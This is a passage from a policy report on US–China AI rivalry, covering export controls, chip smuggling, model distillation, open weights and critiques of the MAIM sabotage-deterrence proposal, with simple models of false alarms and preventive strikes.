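Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres in response, China would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly rebuild the American data centres, and by the late 2030s those factories and robots might make up most of the economy. The United States might already have copied its new model weights somewhere safe. China would carry out the threat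 only if it still considered an uncontrolled intelligence explosion worse than these losses, and leaders who had signed the deal for that reason might no longer be in office.

### What would lengthen the window

Effective audits could slow a breakout as well as detect it. Gan assumes that the follower secretly uses its whole national programme. If audits left it only the 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects them to miss, its own research would run at about 12% of normal speed, given Gan's assumption of diminishing returns. In the simple example with a six-month lag, its catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 26. The true delay might be longer, because the example assumes that copying needs no chips.

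The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Verifying this research would also cost something, but the agreement would still last longer than 18.9 months if the cost of monitoring rose by less than 27%.

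Limiting the growth of compute would directly extend how long a pause could last. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres while algorithms improve slowly. Governments could lift the ban later if extra compute proved to be the safer route, but they would find it very hard to dismantle valuable data centres once they were built. The disadvantage is that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. More compute might also allow the use of large models whose reasoning people can read, which Forethought thinks are probably safer than smaller, less readable models with the same ability.

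A leader could also lengthen the window by slowing the follower. In Gan's simulation, halving diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by 25% raises it to 13.5. Better laboratory security would reduce diffusion, and chip restrictions would slow the follower's research. Plan A would instead make research public, which would give the follower more to copy but make cheating easier to spot.

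## Can denying chips and models hold a rival back?

A leader can slow a follower only by controlling something the follower can't easily replace. For the United States, that has mainly been chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. American AI companies also guard their model weights, block customers who copy their models, and keep some models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

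### From selling chips to renting them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, tightened the 2022 rules a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data and began judging them by performance density, which is computing power relative to size. The bureau also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries because chips could reach China through other countries. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December rules aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

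The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule. It gave close allies almost unrestricted access to chips, gave China and other arms-embargoed countries none, and capped the total for dozens of countries in between, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

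Chinese companies could generally still rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside China that they know will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

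The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, that many H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 38 days but would need a century for 10²⁷ FLOP. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one.

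Companies can get around the rule in several ways. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos, and DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case, without published criteria.

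The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had asked Congress to pass a law giving it this power.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A week later, though, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, when it could have let the suspension lapse.

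### How many chips reach China anyway

Chip smuggling has been large enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had about 9% of the world total, excluding what it rented abroad.

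Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first added up the chips that indictments and journalists allege went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

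The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend on guesswork. The allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of them. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, that rate would imply 1.2 million smuggled chips. The total would be 375,000 if 80% were detected and 3 million if only 10% were.

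Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher figure than Epoch AI in *No Red Flags*, claiming that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all of them were H100s, that would be about 1.2 million chips, using Epoch AI's allowance for the power other equipment needs. If many of them are newer and more efficient, the same power would provide more computing capacity. The claim dates from December 2026, so it may include a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate does not.

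Rented compute may matter more for training the best models, because it comes in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that China rented about a fifth of its compute in November 2026, but a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that more than a third of all China's compute was rented. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it was confident in its estimate of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

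### What the new rule could delay

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as the extra time Chinese companies will need to reach a given amount of frontier compute. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly over a month of delay by the end of 2028. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, the bureau licenses a quarter of that, and a quarter of the rest leaks through intermediaries. The rule would then stop 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 53%, of rented compute and delay Chinese companies by five to six months.

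Enforcement therefore matters as much as the rule's wording. A week after the rule came out, President Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang, a prominent opponent of strict controls, had resigned during a scandal over diverted chips. However, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its list of restricted buyers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

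US curbs on overseas computing show early signs of affecting Chinese developers. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule and that the restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. The sources are anonymous, and GLM-5.5 could easily have been running late before the rule took effect on the 19th.

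China's own chips could replace some of those it is denied. It is uncertain how many China can make, but each is clearly weaker than its American competitors. The Hudson Institute cites public specifications and roadmaps showing that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. It also reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take over most sales at home. That would show that imports had shrunk, but Chinese buyers could still have less compute than they wanted.

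### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability even if the company that built it keeps the weights secret. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce such answers.

Lin reports that Anthropic claimed in September 2026 to have disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI also said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denies that they came from distillation. The American companies have records of who used their models, but also have a commercial interest in making the accusation.

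Blocking distillation and restricting compute affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines a finished model for particular tasks, so blocking it would delay the smaller updates between major releases. A compute shortage would affect the large training runs behind the major releases.

Protecting model weights is now mostly up to the companies. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's export control on them, among other provisions, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Stealing weights would still be illegal, but ChinaTalk expects tighter limits on compute to give Chinese developers more reason to try it.

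### A slower rival is still moving

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in model capabilities. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers. Using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the institute calculates that this should give the Americans a 13-month lead. Distillation closes about half of that gap, leaving 6.5 months. Heffernan writes for an investment website and doesn't give the full method, but the result is near the middle of the AI Futures Project's estimate of 4–8 months.

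A sixteenfold compute gap is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about three months of lead. If that ratio held, a policy that doubled the gap again would add about three months, or half that if the rival still recovered half the lead through distillation. ChinaTalk's figure of around six months is for the delay in compute, and the delay in capability would probably be shorter.

Users notice an even smaller difference. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But everyday questions may not reveal the abilities that worry governments. Heffernan reports that in 2026 American and British government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker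 at cyber tasks than the latest American models.

China keeps advancing in all of these estimates. Four years of controls have not prevented Chinese developers from releasing competitive models and approaching the frontier. It is harder to say how much further ahead China would be without the controls, because nobody can observe that case. But the evidence that Chinese developers pay to rent and smuggle chips shows that they find domestic ones inadequate.

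### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists

Criminals and terrorists are a separate problem because they aren't trying to train the best model. They can use a model somebody else has trained by going through a company's service, stealing it or downloading its weights. Limits on large clusters barely affect them. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, and anyone can rent that many chips by the hour.

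A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. It loses both options once it publishes the weights. Whoever downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies.

Some leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the American lead also roughly measures how long an ability stays out of public reach. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. With a lag of 6.5 months, an ability that first appeared in a closed American model in January would be available in a free download by mid-July. The delay may be longer for cyberattacks, given what the government testers found. Defenders could use that time to repair weaknesses found with the American model.

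Distillation can shorten the delay. It can also move abilities from a closed model that refuses dangerous requests into an open one whose refusals users can remove. Stopping it would therefore help the United States against criminals as well as China.

Both governments have reason to want this kind of control. A gang could use an open Chinese model against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago. When Xi Jinping met Trump in November 2026, he called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a similar problem when they both supported the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while still competing in nuclear weapons.

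The United States and China have different interests in open weights. Chinese developers have won many users with low prices and free downloads, so a limit on publishing weights would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that mainly sell access to closed models. A government may also care less about criminals who attack only its rival.

A joint limit on publishing the most dangerous models would at least be easy to monitor, since everyone can see a published model. The two governments would have to agree on which test results make a model too dangerous to publish, and one might pass off a deliberate release as a leak. They would also know less about each other's progress.

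### What a longer lead is worth

Rhodium Group traces the American debate over export controls to a disagreement about AI that builds better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that whoever first fully automates AI development could gain a decisive lead. They also consider this automation dangerous enough to justify slowing down, but argue that the United States can safely do so only if China does too.

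Gan's model supports part of this, since slowing the follower gave the leader a little more time. But the extra time reduces the danger only if the leader spends it on safety. Export controls don't require American companies to do that, and each has domestic competitors that could overtake it if it slowed down.

A lead could also help in negotiations, and there is some evidence that the two governments use their controls as bargaining chips. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that in November 2025, after trade talks with China, the United States suspended a rule for a year that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. China suspended its minerals ban in the same month. But China also has leverage. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban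 to maintain truce* (2026) reports that its mineral controls helped force the United States to back down in 2025. A control is also useful in a bargain only if the government that imposed it is willing to lift it, and once lifted, it no longer holds the rival back.

### Does denial make a rival harder to watch?

Opponents of strict controls, including Huang, argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest how much this could matter by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad.

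| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| The US enforces strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls leave a wider gap than looser ones for any given growth in Chinese production. But if strict controls caused the fast growth, and growth would have stayed slow under looser ones, the gap in 2030 would be five either way. Strict controls would then have produced a few years of advantage, but also a stronger Chinese chip industry.

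The events of 2025 give some support to both sides. In April the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China itself then limited imports of the H20. Renewed access to the chips was evidently not enough to make China give up on self-reliance, which suggests that looser controls would slow Chinese chip production less than advocates of loosening hope. But China may have limited imports because it had learned that the United States could cut off the supply.

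Chip controls have a clearer effect on monitoring. They encourage smuggling, and anyone compiling a future register of chips would have to find the smuggled ones. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while the H20 was restricted. In Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because tighter controls made it more profitable.

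Rented chips are much easier to locate. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If the November rule drives that work into Chinese data centres with Chinese chips, the United States will lose a way of observing it. But the rule also requires data centre operators to identify their customers, which could fill a gap in the US government's knowledge of rentals.

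It is harder to establish whether denial makes China expect hostility. China imposed its minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for wider American chip controls, and its Foreign Ministry calls the 2026 rule part of an effort to suppress China's technology industry. The United States says the same rule protects against weapons and cyberattacks, so the dispute has the form of a security dilemma.

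Yet some Chinese observers don't see the rule as proof that the US has a settled plan. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that different US agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was waiting patiently while Washington decided what it wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China could still escalate if the next American restriction went further.

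## Would threats to sabotage AI projects keep the peace?

Export controls deny a rival new chips but don't affect the ones it already has. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they hope that fear of sabotage will deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which a state that attacked first could expect to be destroyed too.

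### How MAIM would work

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state has two reasons to fear a rival's lead in AI. The rival might build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system and endanger every country.

Both dangers come mainly from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace, so a small lead could quickly become overwhelming. The leader might then learn to find every enemy submarine or intercept every missile, and its rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it.

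Such fears have led people to consider preventive attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, so these cases show that leaders consider preventive attacks, but not that they readily launch them.

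Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to move up a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. espionage against the developers
2. covert sabotage, which slows a project without revealing that anyone attacked it
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by moving it underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the project would cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

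Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this situation but need to take care to keep it stable. They say the two countries should agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both should also build large data centres far from cities and not harden them against attack, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in 1972 so that both stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help each side avoid attacking data centres that only serve customers. The stand-off is meant to give states time and a reason to agree on verification, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to last for decades.

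### What deterrence needs

Deterrence works only if the rival knows which acts would trigger a response and believes the threat. The threatening state must also be able to detect those acts in time and respond in a way that defeats them or makes them not worth attempting. Finally, the rival must expect to be safe if it holds back, because otherwise it gains nothing by doing so.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, uses a similar checklist. It adds that the rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and must weigh costs and benefits before acting. The essay finds that MAIM fails several of these tests.

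Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by comparing MAIM with MAD. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible, its source is known, and the victim can almost certainly strike back. They find that none of these features is clearly present in MAIM.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this is the wrong standard. Because MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to take revenge after an attack as MAD does, it doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. This answers the objection about striking back, but MAIM still has to meet the general conditions for deterrence.

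### Is there a clear line?

AI progress has no moment as distinct as a missile launch. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, worries about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion may already be in its early stages, since AI coding agents play a crucial role in building new AI.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is the last moment to react, because the same systems could be writing ordinary software one day and designing their successors the next. An earlier line based on what models can do would also be hard to draw. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities and can keep improving it after the main training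 run.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. States could also clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through mild sabotage.

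This answers the demand for precision well, but it is a weaker answer to salami slicing, or crossing a line in small steps. Taking down a power grid is not part of anyone's normal work, but an AI company could gradually reach a recursion by handing a little more of its research to AI each month.

MIRI would instead draw the line at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor, but would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need to draw the line earlier if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. With such a line, MAIM would become a way to enforce limits on compute like those in the draft treaties.

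### Would a rival detect a breakout in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, sees four obstacles to detection:

- **Misleading signs:** A watch on chips and data centres would miss a breakthrough in algorithms, model design or the use of data.
- **Speed:** A laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what had happened.
- **Many laboratories:** At least a dozen in the United States develop advanced models, some at several sites.
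- **Spying:** Because spies can steal methods as well as report on them, a rival has reason to hide its work and to seem less advanced than it is.

Because of these obstacles, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and so tries to strike first.

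Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states might attack each other anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them agreed steps for escalation and a reason to accept inspections. Whether this answers Arnold's objection depends on what states would do without MAIM. If they would attack anyway, agreed steps are an improvement. If most would wait, a policy of preparing and announcing sabotage could turn a misreading into an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

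Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. That would leave time to respond, but the estimate may not hold as compute accumulates. Under Plan A, the recommended US–China deal, an intelligence explosion in 2040 might take about a day.

MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit inspectors. But the threat is credible only if the state making it can already detect when the rival crosses the line, which is what it needs the inspectors for. Without that ability, the state might have to threaten unrelated assets, and its rival would have reason to resist the blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage and adding inspections later. That could work for large, visible projects, but it doesn't solve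 the problem for hidden ones.

### Would sabotage work?

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means persuading a rival that its attempt will fail, rather than on deterrence by punishment, which means ensuring that the rival would lose more than it gained even if it succeeded. MIRI doubts that sabotage can reliably provide denial. Developers can restore a copy of a model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

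Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are very vulnerable. The projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large buildings, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that developers could otherwise spend on research.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them. The stand-off would then be dangerously unstable, because a state that feared a rival's project would have no milder option.

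Even effective sabotage might not deter a determined rival. In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose success would be worth 100 and sabotage would stop 80% of attempts. An attempt would then be worth 20 on average, so a state would go ahead if the project cost less than 20, unless it also feared punishment.

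Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop the rival. Sabotage and the need to guard against it would slow the project down, and a rival that pressed on anyway would reveal its intentions. This answers the objection only by lowering the standard for MAIM's success. Still, a delay could matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, so sabotage that delayed American work by six months could erase much or all of that lead, though both countries could still be racing.

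### Would anyone carry out the threat?

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to risk nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff.

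MAIM also conflicts with current norms, because governments regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that an attempt to gain total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China do.

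Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the saboteur need not be identified, since fear of sabotage from any source can deter a project. This is true for stopping a project, but the sabotage in their escalation ladder is also supposed to serve as a warning. A developer that mistakes sabotage of a training run for an ordinary fault receives no warning. If it suspects sabotage but blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against an innocent one. Russia could cause such confusion. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

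Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could also refuse to accept mutual vulnerability. It would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. If both powers did this, each would be harder to attack and to watch.

### Would restraint be safe?

A state that stops short of the AI development that would trigger sabotage needs to know that its rival won't attack anyway or use the pause to overtake it. That is hard to promise, because chips that serve customers could quickly be switched to running AI that develops more capable AI, so a state that complies still looks dangerous. MIRI adds that neither the United States nor China is likely to be content with a position that might leave it inferior.

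Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China did too. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. A state that threatens sabotage would therefore have to limit its own projects as well.

Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

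Resilience conflicts with MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable. A state that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first or respond in panic. But if its defences also protect a project to build superintelligence, a rival loses the means to stop the project and may want to attack before the defences are ready. Making power grids, hospitals and military communications more resilient avoids much of this problem, because the project itself remains vulnerable.

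### Preventive attack when arming is hidden

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies preventive attacks, which a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In its model, the rival becomes stronger by choosing to invest in weapons. If the investment is perfectly visible, the model predicts peace, because the rival knows that arming would provoke an attack and so doesn't arm. MAIM relies on the same reasoning.

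If a state can hide its investment in weapons, it may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late for a rival to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes but the United States thought Iraq was hiding them.

Not every new weapon creates this problem. In the appendix, Debs and Monteiro define the effect of arming as smaller than its cost if

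*δ*[*w*(1) − *w*(0)] ≤ *k*

where *w*(1) and *w*(0) are what the state could expect from a war with and without the new weapon, *δ* is again the discount factor, and *k* is the cost of arming. If *δ* is 0.95 and the weapon raises the expected value of war from 2 to 8, the left side is 5.7. At a cost of 6, the state has no reason to arm and its opponent has nothing to fear. At a cost of 1, arming is tempting.

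A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would see a huge gain in building it secretly. It would assume that its rival was tempted too, and might therefore suspect a secret project even when there was none.

### How false alarms affect the choice to strike

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance in any year that its rival is attempting a secret breakout. Its intelligence agencies would detect 80% of attempts, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, there would be 50 attempts, and the agencies would detect 40 of them. They would also raise 95 false alarms in the 950 years without an attempt. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be true.

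Suppose an unanswered breakout would do the government 100 units of harm, while a strike would bring 40 units of harm through retaliation and other damage, whether the alarm is true or false. If strikes always stop a breakout, the government gains by striking when the chance that an alarm is true exceeds 40%. If strikes work only half the time, that chance must exceed 80%.

| False alarms in years without an attempt | Chance that an alarm is true | Strike if strikes always work? | Strike if they work half the time? |
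|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 5% | 46% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 30% | No | No |
| 20% | 17% | No | No |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a government with reliable weapons would strike even though more than half of its alarms were false. A rival that never cheated would have about a 40% chance of being attacked within ten years. More effective sabotage can make attacks on innocent states more likely because the government needs less evidence to act. If the government waited, it would avoid attacking on false alarms but also fail to act on the true ones. In either case, it would fail to detect a fifth of all breakouts.

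False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose the rival values a successful breakout at 100 and loses 30 from any strike, and the government strikes after every alarm. If cheating has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm, it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30, or −4. With a 5% false-alarm rate, holding back is worth −1.5, so the rival holds back. With a 20% rate, holding back is worth −6, so the rival does better by cheating, because it may well be attacked either way and only cheating gives it a chance of winning.

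The result also depends on how much harm the government expects from a breakout. If the harm from an unanswered breakout were 1,000 instead of 100, a 4% suspicion would be enough to justify a strike that always works. A government with no intelligence on its rival would then attack on its initial suspicion of 5%. With the intelligence in the example, a year without an alarm would reduce its suspicion to about 1%, and it would wait. Even imperfect monitoring can therefore prevent a war. But if the harm were 10,000, the government would attack even after a quiet year.

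The loss from a strike is fixed at 40 in these figures. A nuclear war could be as bad as losing the race, or worse, so fear of retaliation might deter a government that would otherwise attack. That fear would also make MAIM's threat harder to believe.

### Leaders may not believe in superintelligence

All of this assumes that leaders take superintelligence seriously, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that many may not. The researchers find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders might also doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme.

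Superintelligence also might not bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney note that progress could be gradual, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that nuclear forces might remain safe from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a few months' lead into an enormous gap in capability. They also expect analysts in both countries to understand the danger. Since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, they could be ready to act before political leaders were convinced.

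A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't threaten to attack over it or expect a rival to, so disbelief reduces the danger of war but also removes the deterrent. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. By then, they would have little time to agree on red lines or check the evidence. A dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories could make matters worse.

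### Evidence from games and estimates

No published wargame or survey appears to have tested MAIM directly and counted the outcomes. The closest evidence comes from games about the wider AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one that typically has four teams playing governments and companies. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This suggests that the fear behind MAIM is plausible, but the finding doesn't show how often a real government would attack, and players don't face the real consequences of an attack.

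Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. In his admittedly small sample, not even unrestricted cyberwarfare or physical strikes halted AI development. The exercises reflect their designers' assumptions about sabotage, so they can't show whether it would work in reality.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a theoretical model, which starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both states choose to carry out the sabotage that MAIM's supporters hope will only need to be threatened. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable.

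Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and gives his own probabilities for three steps:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
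| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

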